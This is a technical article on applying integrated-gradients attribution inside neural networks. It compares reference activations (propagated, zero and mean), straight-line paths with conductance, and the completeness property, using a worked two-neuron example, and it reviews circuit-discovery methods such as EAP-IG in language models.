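# Baselines and completeness when integrated gradients is applied at hidden layers

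## Integrated gradients and the hidden layers of a transformer

Integrated gradients is an attribution method, which means it divides a neural network's output among the network's inputs. If a network labels a photograph "fireboat", the method gives each pixel a score for how much it raised or lowered the score of that label. If a network sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, each word gets a score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tested it on image, text and chemistry networks. In the question network, the words "how many" pushed the output towards a numeric answer, which was reassuring, but the name "charles" pushed it towards yes/no, which was less so.

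Attributing an outcome to a cause means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise, as when someone blames a burst pipe for a wet kitchen floor. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution relative to a baseline input x′, which represents the absence of whatever the network responds to. Given a network F, the actual input x and the baseline x′, an attribution returns one number for each feature of x. They use a black picture as the baseline for images. For text, they use zeros in place of the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that a language model substitutes for words before any other computation.

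Researchers also apply integrated gradients inside language models, to find out which activations produced an answer. The baseline must then consist of activations too, so a black image or blank text is not enough by itself, and there is more than one reasonable way to choose those activations. The scores depend on this choice, and in some cases changing it moves most of the credit from one part of the model to another.

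### The method for inputs

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives a simple attribution, but this method fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As x increases from a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at x = 1 and staying there. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so x receives an attribution of zero even though it caused the entire change in output.

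Integrated gradients uses gradients from all along the way. Draw the straight line from x′ to x, take the derivative of the output with respect to feature i at every point of the line, average these derivatives, and multiply the average by the distance that feature i covered:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

The number α marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline input to 1 at the actual input. In the ReLU case, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Implementations approximate the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network.

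The score of 1 equals the change in the output, and this holds in general. Completeness is the property that the attributions sum to the output at the end of the path minus the output at its start:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The proof is short. Write γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′) for the point on the line at position α. Adding up the formula over all features, and moving the sum inside the integral, gives

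∫₀¹ Σᵢ ∂F/∂xᵢ( γ(α) ) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) dα

Each xᵢ − x′ᵢ is the rate at which feature i changes as α grows. By the chain rule, the sum under the integral is therefore d/dα F(γ(α)), the rate at which the output changes along the line. Integrating that rate gives the net change, F(γ(1)) − F(γ(0)) = F(x) − F(x′). This is the fundamental theorem for line integrals, which *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) covers in a one-line footnote. The function must be smooth enough, as networks built from ReLUs and similar parts are. The argument does not require the path to be straight or the variables to be inputs.

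Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the change in the function's output, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided among the features. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) changes by 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller of the two along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages the resulting changes over all orders, which gives each variable ½. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

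Completeness is one of several axioms, or required properties, that they use to justify the method. Two others come first in their paper:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however their builders wired them.

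The 2017 paper treats sensitivity as a consequence of completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this does not follow for attribution methods in general. It does hold for integrated gradients, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for all the others, and the one that changed receives the whole difference in output. Lundstrom and colleagues also showed that the 2017 paper's uniqueness claim, that only methods which integrate gradients along a path satisfy a certain set of axioms, was false as stated and needed a further axiom. The axioms are little help in choosing a baseline, because integrated gradients satisfies them for any x′.

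The choice of baseline therefore needs its own justification. Sundararajan and colleagues ask that the output at the baseline be near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself rather than a difference. With such a baseline, they could report that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one molecule's prediction score and all other pairs for −3%. They also ask that the baseline contain no signal. A slightly altered picture of a microscope can score zero for "elephant", but attributions measured from it would partly describe the microscope. Even a black picture has a drawback. Lundstrom and colleagues note that a black pixel gets zero credit, even in a picture of a blackbird, because it matches the baseline.

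Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. An all-zero embedding corresponds to no word, but Sundararajan and colleagues defend it as a baseline, arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists four options for the language model RoBERTa: zeros, the embedding of the mask token (a placeholder that hides a word during training), the embedding of the padding token (filler that brings short texts up to length), and the average of all the input embeddings. The baseline determines what the attribution measures, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says, so there is no reason to expect these options to give the same attributions.

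### What a transformer offers for attribution

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding. It then applies a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional network). At every token position the model carries a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding and to which each attention and MLP layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the residual stream at any depth as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A final linear map turns the last residual vectors into logits, one raw score for each possible next token. F is usually a logit or the difference between two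 logits.

Attention moves information between positions by transforming part of the vector at one token and adding it to the vector at another. The MLP acts on each position separately. It expands the residual vector into a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. The entries of the longer list are the MLP neurons.

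*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four places in a transformer that a researcher can attribute to: the residual stream, the attention outputs, the MLP neurons and the MLP outputs after the projection. Each is a grid of numbers with a row for every token position and a column for every coordinate, and attribution gives every cell a score. That score is the credit for one coordinate, such as a neuron, at one position, and adding up a row gives the total credit for that position.

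Once attention has run, a token's row in such a grid no longer reflects only that token. Elhage and colleagues think that the residual stream often reserves space for information about other tokens. A high score at the position of "Paris" in a late layer therefore applies to whatever information the vector there holds, which may have little to do with the word.

Columns are hard to interpret for a different reason. The coordinates of the residual stream are not special, because one could rotate them all, rotate the neighbouring weights to match, and have the same model. The credit of a single MLP neuron is easier to interpret, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron individually. Arora and colleagues found evidence that this difference matters. They used a version of integrated gradients to rank the internal units of Llama 3.1 8B by their effect on the model's choice between verb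 forms such as "is" and "are", then looked for the smallest set of units that would preserve the choice. The sets made of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets made of MLP outputs.

### The missing reference activation

To apply integrated gradients at a hidden layer, cut the model in two there. The lower network h takes the input x to the activations of the layer, the upper network g takes those activations to the output, and

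F(x) = g(h(x))

If the layer is the residual stream after the tenth block, h is the embedding and the first ten blocks, and g is everything above. Now treat the activations z = h(x) as though they were the input and g as though it were the whole network. Choose a vector b of the same shape, the reference activation, and integrate along the straight line from b to z. The credit of hidden unit j is

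Aⱼ = (zⱼ − bⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ( b + α(z − b) ) dα

This method is called layer integrated gradients. If g depends only on the layer's activations, the same proof of completeness applies and gives Σⱼ Aⱼ = F(x) − g(b). Implementation invariance carries over only in part, because two models with the same F can have quite different hidden layers, and their hidden attributions will then differ too.

The formula does not specify the baseline b. The 2017 definition covers only input features, and its advice about baselines concerns images and embeddings. Running a black image through h gives one possible b, but the formula works equally well with any other vector of the right shape, including vectors that no input would produce. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) avoids the question by using conductance, which keeps the path in the input space and follows the hidden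 units along it. The literature has not settled on this approach. Arora and colleagues attribute what they call a profusion of techniques, not all of which satisfy the original axioms, to the lack of guidance on internals in the original paper.

In practice, b is usually one of three baselines. One is a propagated baseline, which is the activation that a baseline input produces at the layer. Captum, an attribution library for PyTorch, computes it by running a baseline input supplied by the user forward to the layer. If the user supplies none, Captum uses an input of zeros, which generally produces activations that are not all zero at the hidden layer. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) used a propagated baseline at the first language block of models that take both text and images, replacing the user's text with padding tokens and the photograph with a black image.

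A zero baseline sets every hidden value to 0 directly. *LAYA* (2025) uses one to score whole layers. Arora and colleagues start from the activations produced by a counterfactual prompt, which differs from the original in a few tokens and changes the correct answer ("The parent" for "The parents"). They use a zero baseline when they have no such prompt.

Another candidate is a mean baseline, a single average activation. *IG-Lens* (2026) takes the mean over the sequence. *LIG* (2026) instead compares the zero vector with a reference in which every token starts from the vector of the token under study.

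### A two-neuron example

A toy model makes the differences visible. It has one input, t, which runs from 0 (the baseline input) to 1 (the actual input), and a hidden layer of two neurons. The lower network computes

h(t) = (1 + 2t, 1 + 4t(1 − t))

and the upper network multiplies the two neurons, g(z) = z₁ · z₂. At t = 1 the activations are (3, 1) and the output is 3. At t = 0 they are (1, 1) and the output is 1.

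At the input, t is the only feature, so completeness requires that it receive the whole change in output, 3 − 1 = 2. The gradient at t = 1 alone would be misleading. The output rises to about 4.4 near t = 0.7 and then falls back to 3, so the gradient at t = 1 is −10, which has the wrong sign as well as the wrong size. Completeness also provides a check on the arithmetic. Averaging the gradient over 20 evenly spaced points, as the 2017 paper describes, gives 1.59 instead of 2, and 100 points give 1.92. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding points until the sum approximately matches the change in output.

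At the hidden layer there are two neurons to share the credit, and the reference matters. The propagated baseline is h(0) = (1, 1), even though the input behind it is zero. The zero baseline is (0, 0). For the mean baseline, suppose that the average activation over some dataset is (2, 0). Layer integrated gradients then gives:

| Reference activation b | Output g(b) | Credit of neuron 1 | Credit of neuron 2 | Total |
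|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagated, (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Zero, (0, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mean, (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

Every row satisfies completeness, because the total equals 3 minus the output at the baseline. But neuron 1 gets all the credit in the first row, half in the second and a sixth in the third, although the model, the input and the output stay the same. The zero and mean baselines give the same total, so checking the sum could not distinguish them. No value of t produces either of these baselines. The first neuron is 0 only at t = −0.5, where the second is −2, and it is 2 only at t = 0.5, where the second is 2.

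The model reaches the propagated baseline, but neuron 2's attribution is odd in another way. The neuron's activation is 1 at both t = 0 and t = 1, so the distance in the formula is zero and the neuron gets no credit. Between those endpoints, its activation rises to 2 and returns to 1, but the straight line from (1, 1) to (3, 1) keeps it at 1 throughout.

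## Straight and curved paths through a hidden layer

The zero attribution for neuron 2 therefore comes from integrating along the straight line. The path that the layer's activations follow as the input moves from t = 0 to t = 1 has the same endpoints, (1, 1) and (3, 1), so any difference between the attributions along the two paths is due to the path alone.

The reference and the path are separate choices, although a baseline input x′ supplies both. Running x′ through the lower network gives a reference activation, and running every point between x′ and x through it gives a curve from that reference to the actual activations. A zero or mean activation baseline supplies only the reference. Usually no input produces it, so there is no curve to follow and the straight line is the obvious choice. The choice of path therefore comes up mainly when the baseline is propagated from an input.

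### Four scores from the same two endpoints

As before, γ(α) is the point at position α on the line from x′ to x. The activations at this point are z(α) = h(γ(α)), which trace a curve from b to h(x). There are at least four ways to score hidden unit j from these quantities.

One is layer integrated gradients, which uses only the endpoints and the straight line between them.

Conductance starts from the input. Dhamdhere and colleagues take the integrated gradient of input feature i and keep only the part that flows through unit j:

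Cᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

The first derivative is evaluated at z(α) and the second at γ(α). Summing over all input features gives Cⱼ, the unit's conductance.

Internal influence, which Klas Leino and colleagues proposed in 2018, is the average gradient along the curve, with no distance in it:

Iⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ( z(α) ) dα

The fourth score multiplies that average by the difference between the endpoints:

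Hⱼ = (zⱼ(1) − zⱼ(0)) · Iⱼ

This method combines gradients taken along the curved path with the distance along the straight one. Researchers who look for circuits in language models call it EAP-IG (inputs).

In the two-neuron model, the upper network is a product, so the gradient for each neuron is the value of the other. The straight line gives (2, 0), as before. On the curve, neuron 2 averages 5/3 and neuron 1 averages 2, so the internal influences of neurons 1 and 2 are 5/3 and 2, respectively. Multiplying these by the distances, 2 and 0, gives hybrid scores of 10/3 and 0.

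Conductance needs the speed of each neuron as well. Neuron 1 moves at a constant speed of 2, so its score is 2 · 5/3 = 10/3. Neuron 2 moves at speed 4 − 8t, which is positive in the first half and negative in the second, and its score is

∫₀¹ (1 + 2t)(4 − 8t) dt = ∫₀¹ (4 − 16t²) dt = −4/3

| Score | Gradients averaged along | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer integrated gradients | straight line | 2 | 0 | 2 |
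| Conductance | curve, weighted by speed | 10/3 | −4/3 | 2 |
| Hybrid | curve | 10/3 | 0 | 10/3 |
| Internal influence | curve | 5/3 | 2 | 11/3 |

The output changes by 2, and only the first two scores add up to that.

Internal influence need not sum to the change in the output, because it measures how sensitive the output is to a unit and ignores how far the unit moved. This can also give it the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a network with one hidden unit, y = −x, whose output is y. When x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1, but the unit's internal influence is +1, while its conductance is −1, equal to the change in the output.

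The hybrid score fails less obviously. It replaces a neuron's changing speed with its average speed. This doesn't affect the score for neuron 1, whose speed is constant. But neuron 2 moves up early, when its gradient is small, and down late, when its gradient is large. Multiplying its average gradient by its average speed ignores this pattern. For each unit, conductance minus the hybrid score equals the covariance between the unit's gradient and its speed along the path, which is −4/3 for neuron 2.

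### Conductance as a path integral

Conductance seems to take a lot of computation because its definition requires the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to every input feature, at every point of the path. Dhamdhere and colleagues had to add their own gradient operators to TensorFlow, and they limited one of their experiments to 100 images because the computation scaled badly.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that most of this work is unnecessary. Their proof needs only the chain rule. Start with the sum over input features:

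Cⱼ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

At position α, input feature i has the value γᵢ(α) = x′ᵢ + α(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). The distance xᵢ − x′ᵢ is therefore the rate dγᵢ/dα, which is the same at every point of the line. Substitute it and move the sum inside the integral:

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ Σᵢ ∂g/∂zⱼ · ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ · dγᵢ/dα dα

The factor ∂g/∂zⱼ does not depend on i, so it can leave the sum:

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ · ( Σᵢ ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ · dγᵢ/dα ) dα

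By the chain rule, the bracket is the rate at which unit j changes as the input moves:

Cⱼ = ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂zⱼ( z(α) ) · dzⱼ/dα dα

The formula no longer contains the input features. It is now integrated gradients with the hidden layer as the input and the curve z(α) as the path, which is a case of the more general method that Sundararajan and colleagues called path integrated gradients. Layer integrated gradients is another case, in which the path is a straight line. On that path dzⱼ/dα is the constant zⱼ − bⱼ, so it can move outside the integral. When the lower network is linear apart from a constant, the curve z(α) is also a straight line and the two methods agree.

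Completeness follows by the same argument as for inputs. Summing the last formula over all units gives the integral of d/dα g(z(α)), which equals F(x) − F(x′) whatever the shape of the curve.

In practice Shrikumar and colleagues replace the integral with a sum. Take n evenly spaced inputs x⁽ᵏ⁾ = x′ + (k/n)(x − x′), and at each one multiply the gradient by the step that the unit has just taken:

Cⱼ ≈ Σₖ₌₁ⁿ ∂F/∂zⱼ( x⁽ᵏ⁾ ) · ( hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − hⱼ(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

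One forward and one backward pass per point are enough for all the units in the layer, so the amount of computation is close to that of ordinary integrated gradients.

On the two-neuron model, the sum gives (2, 0) with one step, which is the straight-line answer. It gives (3, −1) with two steps, (3.25, −1.25) with four and (3.32, −1.32) with ten. The total is 2 every time because the errors happen to cancel in this model, since neuron 1 moves in equal steps and neuron 2 finishes where it started. A correct total is the usual accuracy check, but it doesn't guarantee that the individual scores have converged, so with conductance it makes sense to increase n until the scores stop changing.

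### Credit for a neuron that ends where it began

Neuron 2 gets an attribution of −4/3 even though its value is 1 at both ends of the path. The two neurons are multiplied together, so a change in neuron 2 affects the output more when neuron 1 is larger. Neuron 2 rises from 1 to 2 while neuron 1 is between 1 and 2, which adds 4/3 to the output. It then falls back to 1 while neuron 1 is between 2 and 3, subtracting 8/3.

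Lundstrom and colleagues explain this more generally using monotone paths, along which no coordinate reverses direction. A straight line is monotone, and on any monotone path a coordinate that starts and ends at the same value stays constant, so it gets no credit. They point out that the hidden-layer path that conductance uses need not be monotone, even though the input moves in a straight line.

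Attributions along a path that turns back can also violate sensitivity. Completeness implies that axiom on monotone paths but not on others, as Lundstrom and colleagues note. In the running example, conductance violates it if neuron 2 dips instead of rising, with h₂(t) = 1 − 6t(1 − t). The endpoints are still (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the output still goes from 1 to 3, but neuron 2 now averages 0 along the path. Neuron 1 therefore gets a conductance of 0, even though it is the only neuron whose value differs between the endpoints, and neuron 2 gets the whole 2.

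Whether this counts against conductance depends on what the score is for. In the original model at t = 1, setting neuron 2 to its reference value changes nothing, because it is already 1. Setting neuron 1 to its reference value lowers the output from 3 to 1. Layer integrated gradients gives (2, 0), which matches both interventions, while conductance does not. For someone who wants to know what would happen if a neuron had its reference value, the conductance score of −4/3 is misleading.

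Conductance instead measures how the change from x′ to x reached the output through this layer. It has two advantages for this purpose. First, the model produces every activation on the curve, whereas the straight line passes through (2, 1), which no input produces because neuron 2 equals 2 whenever neuron 1 does. (The inputs along the way are blends of x and x′ and may be strange too, but the activations are the ones the model computes for them.) Second, conductance links the hidden units to the input features. The numbers Cᵢⱼ form a table with a row for each input feature and a column for each hidden unit. Each row adds up to that feature's integrated gradient, and each column adds up to that unit's conductance.

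Lundstrom and colleagues used that table to study a photograph of two traffic lights. They summed Cᵢⱼ over only the pixels around one light, which ranks the hidden units of a convolutional layer by their contribution to that region's attribution. When they removed the top 1% of these units, the classifier's confidence changed little, from 0.981 to 0.996, but the input attributions shifted from the right-hand light to the left-hand one. When they instead removed the top 1% by ordinary conductance, the confidence fell to 0.939 and the attributions scattered. Layer integrated gradients provides no such breakdown by input, because its formula depends on the input only through h(x).

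### An argument for the straight line from coordinates

A further axiom that might settle the choice of path concerns coordinates. The axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, so we can rotate them until one points from b to h(x). The reference and the actual activation then differ only in their coordinate along that axis. The proposed axiom requires that this coordinate get all the credit, on the grounds that the others are inactive and cannot have influenced anything.

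The straight line meets this requirement because the other coordinates stay constant along it. The argument also includes the stronger claim that no other path meets it.

It has two steps. The first takes the usual axioms and concludes, from a theorem that Friedman published in 2004, that any acceptable method must be a monotone path method or a weighted average of several. The second rules out every path but one by means of a test function. Let u be the distance travelled in the direction of h(x), let v be the distance off to the side, and consider

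u · exp(−c v²)

with c a positive constant. This function grows along the straight line and shrinks away from it. If a path strays sideways and returns, integration by parts shows that the sideways coordinates together receive ∫ (1 − exp(−c v²)) du. On a monotone path u never decreases, so this credit is positive for any real detour. Positive amounts cannot cancel in an average, so a method that gives the sideways coordinates nothing must put all its weight on the straight line.

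The second step holds, but the first has a gap, which Lundstrom and colleagues found in the original argument for integrated gradients. Friedman's theorem is about sharing costs, for instance among customers of a joint service. It applies to costs that are zero when nobody demands anything and never fall when demand rises, and it considers only methods that never charge anyone a negative share. Under those conditions, averages of monotone path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity (the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of the scores) and the dummy axiom (a variable with no effect gets zero).

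A neural network's output can fall when a feature rises, so negative scores have to be allowed. Once they are, paths that turn back satisfy the same three axioms, as Lundstrom and colleagues prove with a counterexample of this kind. On such paths u can decrease, the sideways credit can have either sign, and the cancellation that the second step ruled out becomes possible. It is also uncertain whether only path methods satisfy the axioms.

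Lundstrom and colleagues repair the first step by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no variable gets a negative score if the function never decreases along any monotone path from the baseline to the input. With this axiom they recover Friedman's conclusion for smooth functions and, under some conditions on the paths, for networks built from ReLUs and similar components. The coordinate argument then holds.

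The repair changes little in the choice between the straight line and conductance, though. The product z₁ · z₂ never falls on a monotone path from (1, 1) to (3, 1), yet conductance gives neuron 2 a negative score, so the new axiom already excludes conductance without the coordinate requirement. The coordinate requirement also excludes it directly. Only neuron 1 differs between (1, 1) and (3, 1), so the requirement assigns all the attribution to neuron 1, whereas conductance assigns 10/3 to neuron 1 and −4/3 to neuron 2. Someone who thinks neuron 2 influenced the output along the way will reject the requirement.

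Conductance stays consistent when the axes rotate, because the curve z(α) does not change and a given direction receives the same credit in every set of perpendicular axes that contains it. It does violate the stronger requirement that a direction receive no credit when its value is the same at both endpoints. The argument from arbitrary axes applies to the residual stream but not to MLP neurons, whose axes are not arbitrary.

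Earlier attempts to prove uniqueness relied on the weaker condition that shifting or rescaling a single variable should not change its credit. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in two of these attempts, both from 2020, and closed it with the same axiom. They also report Lerma and Lucas's observation that other single paths satisfy all the axioms of the 2017 paper, although these are less simple than a straight line.

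### The tests of 2018

Early experiments on hidden units compared conductance with cruder scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested an Inception image classifier, whose convolutional layers consist of filters that each respond to one pattern, on 100 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they switched off the ten highest-scoring filters one at a time and recorded how much the predicted label's pre-softmax score dropped. These drops had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.487 with internal influence and 0.07 with plain activation.

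Gradient times activation, the simple product that integrated gradients was meant to improve on, had the highest correlation, 0.92. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as an artefact, because removing a single filter while the rest of the network stays the same amounts to measuring a slope in one large step, which favours a score based on the local slope. That seems right, but the way they removed filters probably contributed too. They set a filter's bias to minus infinity, which forces its activation to zero, whereas conductance compares the filter with its activation on a baseline image.

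"How Important Is a Neuron?" illustrates how gradient times activation can overshoot with a unit y that feeds into max(y − 1, 0), where y is just below 1. The gradient is zero there, so the example works only if y is slightly above 1 instead. At y = 1.01, the output is 0.01 and the gradient is 1, so the method attributes 1.01 to the unit, about a hundred times the output, while the unit's conductance is 0.01.

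Removing several filters together is a harder test for a local slope. When Dhamdhere and colleagues removed filters in order of conductance, the predicted label changed after 3.7 filters on average, and only 3 of the 100 photographs needed more than ten. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the label for 5 photographs. They also used each score to choose a few filters typical of a class, then trained small classifiers on those filters. Averaged over four sets of labels, five filters chosen by conductance gave 69% accuracy, compared with 57% for gradient times activation. With twenty filters, the gap narrowed to 88% against 84%.

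Shrikumar and colleagues ran a more closely matched test on a network that recognises handwritten digits, with a black image as the baseline. In a given layer, they ablated the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their activations on the black image, fixing them at those reference values instead of at zero. They then compared the change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. The mean absolute error for conductance was 458 in the first convolutional layer and 256 in the second. A single gradient multiplied by the difference from the reference had almost the same errors, 457 and 255. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from a reference back through the network by fixed rules, had errors of 422 and 146. It took 15 seconds, against 564 for conductance with ten steps, but it lacks implementation invariance.

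Integrating along the curve gave no measurable benefit on that task. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because a single gradient fails wherever the output has levelled off. Neither group tested the straight line in activation space, so the 2018 results are some evidence about integration but don't show which path is better.

### The hybrid score in circuit discovery

That comparison came later, from people looking for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a model's network of attention heads and MLPs that is enough to carry out some task. Their basic tool is activation patching. They run the model on a clean prompt such as "The keys on the cabinet", replace one activation with its value on a corrupted prompt ("The key on the cabinet"), and measure how much the preference for "are" over "is" changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components,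 so patching them one by one is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the difference between the two activations by the gradient on the clean prompt.

A single gradient can be zero even when the activation matters. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore averaged gradients over several inputs and named the result EAP-IG. Let e and e′ be the embeddings of the clean and the corrupted prompt, aᵤ and a′ᵤ the outputs of component u on each, and L a loss that falls as the model does better. The score of the edge from u to v is

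(a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∇ᵥL( e′ + (k/m)(e − e′) )

where ∇ᵥ is the gradient with respect to the input of v. The model runs on blended embeddings, so the gradients come from the curve that the hidden layers follow. The difference in front comes from the endpoints. This is the hybrid score, in a version for edges.

In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the gradients:

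- Input interpolation is their own method, with m = 5.
- Activation interpolation, from Samuel Marks and colleagues, sets the activations themselves to blends of their clean and corrupted values. It has to treat each sublayer in turn, so its cost grows with the depth of the model.
- A shortcut in the code of Joseph Miller and colleagues blends all the components at once, each between its corrupted value and whatever value it currently has.
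- The Clean-Corrupted baseline, which Neel Nanda suggested, takes the gradient on the clean prompt and the gradient on the corrupted prompt and averages the two.

They judged each method by the faithfulness of its circuits, meaning how much of the model's performance remains when every edge outside the circuit carries corrupted activations. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, input and activation interpolation did about equally well. Input interpolation beat the shortcut on every task except the one where the model must identify who receives an object, but it beat the Clean-Corrupted baseline only on subject–verb agreement.

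The strength of the Clean-Corrupted baseline matters for the choice of path. It uses gradients only at the endpoints, which the straight line and the curve share, so it is the same for both. In the two-neuron model it gives (2, 0), the same result as layer integrated gradients, because the gradient of a product changes at a constant rate along a straight line. If two endpoint gradients are nearly enough to find a good circuit, then circuit quality on these tasks is weak evidence about what happens between the endpoints. Hanna and colleagues suspect that clean and corrupted activations are closer together than a photograph and a black image. That would leave the curve less room to depart from the straight line, and would also explain why five steps are enough where Sundararajan and colleagues recommended at least 20.

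Faithfulness also tests only whether the right edges rank highest, so the scores can be wrong in size without affecting it. In the main experiments of Hanna and colleagues, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects of patching on every task, better than EAP's, but its estimates of those effects were not reliably more accurate than EAP's. The two interpolations may also differ more in larger models than they did in GPT-2 small. On a benchmark for Llama 3.1 that Arora and colleagues cite, input interpolation has an average error of 0.10 and activation interpolation 0.16, although plain EAP, which uses one gradient, has a lower error than either, at 0.08.

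Arora and colleagues describe the competing definitions in an appendix and favor conductance. They call it arguably the most principled way to apply integrated gradients to a model's internals and regret that recent benchmarks omit it. They consider input interpolation nearly the same as conductance but with a misspecified path integral, which makes it a reasonable approximation if the hidden unit moves at a fairly constant speed. Even so, they use activation interpolation in their own experiments, which treats the hidden unit as if it were an input.

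The appendix definitions contain two mistakes that affect implementation. The integral for conductance moves each unit in a straight line from its reference value to its actual value, which would define a different quantity. The sum directly below it uses the actual steps and agrees with Shrikumar and colleagues. The sums for the two interpolation methods also omit the division by the number of steps, so with ten steps they are ten times too large. The main text places the division correctly.

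The formula for activation interpolation sets a single unit to a blended value but leaves the values of its neighbours unspecified. If they stay at their actual values, the integral equals the effect of ablating that unit alone, and completeness is lost. In the two-neuron model with a baseline of zeros, each neuron would then get 3, for a total of 6, although the output changes by only 3. Interpolating the whole layer together gives each neuron 1.5. According to Hanna and colleagues, Marks and colleagues interpolate one sublayer at a time, which avoids the problem.

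These definitions are similar enough that later papers have confused them. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe EAP-IG as using a straight line between the original and corrupted activations, and they attribute this to Hanna and colleagues, whose line runs between embeddings. They measured the gradient for one edge along such a line and found it close to zero over the first and last fifth, which means that much of the average is taken over stretches that carry no information. They instead use a path that adapts to the model, starting at the clean activation and taking steps that bring the output closer to the corrupted output. They report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful.

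As an attribution method, though, EAP-GP shares the hybrid score's weakness and has another. It multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the endpoints, even though its path is curved. The update rule also doesn't guarantee that the path reaches the corrupted activation, because different activations can produce the same output. There is therefore no reason to expect its scores to sum to a difference in output, though they may still be useful for ranking edges.

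The confusion has practical consequences in CircuitKIT, a software library that Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its recommended default is EAP-IG, which they say satisfies completeness. Their formula uses activation interpolation, moving the input of component v between its corrupted and clean values. The claim is true of that formula in a limited sense. The input of v is the sum of the outputs that reach it, so with enough steps, the scores of all the edges into v add up to the effect of patching the whole input of v while everything else stays clean. This gives a separate total for each component, but it doesn't divide the model's output among all its edges.

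But Seth and colleagues cite Hanna and colleagues for EAP-IG, and their list of algorithms has a separate entry, "eap-ig-activations", which they class as experimental, so the default probably interpolates inputs. If so, the formula in the paper describes "eap-ig-activations", and the default does not satisfy completeness. A user can check by adding up the scores of all the edges into one component and comparing the total with the effect of patching that component's entire input. As the number of steps grows, the two numbers converge if the algorithm interpolates activations, but generally settle at different values if it interpolates inputs, like the 10/3 and the 2 in the two-neuron model.

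## What completeness guarantees at a hidden layer

Summing the scores is a useful check only if we know what the total should be. At a hidden layer, the expected total depends on the reference activation and on whether the input can affect the output without passing through the layer.

### The total depends on the reference

Along any path from b to h(x), the attributions sum to

Σⱼ Aⱼ = g(h(x)) − g(b) = F(x) − g(b)

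g(b) is the model's output when the whole layer is set to its baseline value b. For a propagated baseline, b = h(x′), so g(b) = F(x′) and the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). For any other baseline, they sum to F(x) − F(x′) only if g(b) equals F(x′).

Such coincidences are easy to construct. In the two-neuron model, the reference (0.5, 2) and the propagated baseline (1, 1) both give an output of 1, so the attributions sum to 2 in both cases. But layer integrated gradients gives the neurons 3.75 and −1.75 from (0.5, 2), and 2 and 0 from (1, 1).

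Completeness constrains the scores far less in a real model. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so a ten-token prompt produces 30,720 scores. Completeness fixes only their sum, so dividing the total evenly among them would also satisfy it, and that requires no gradients.

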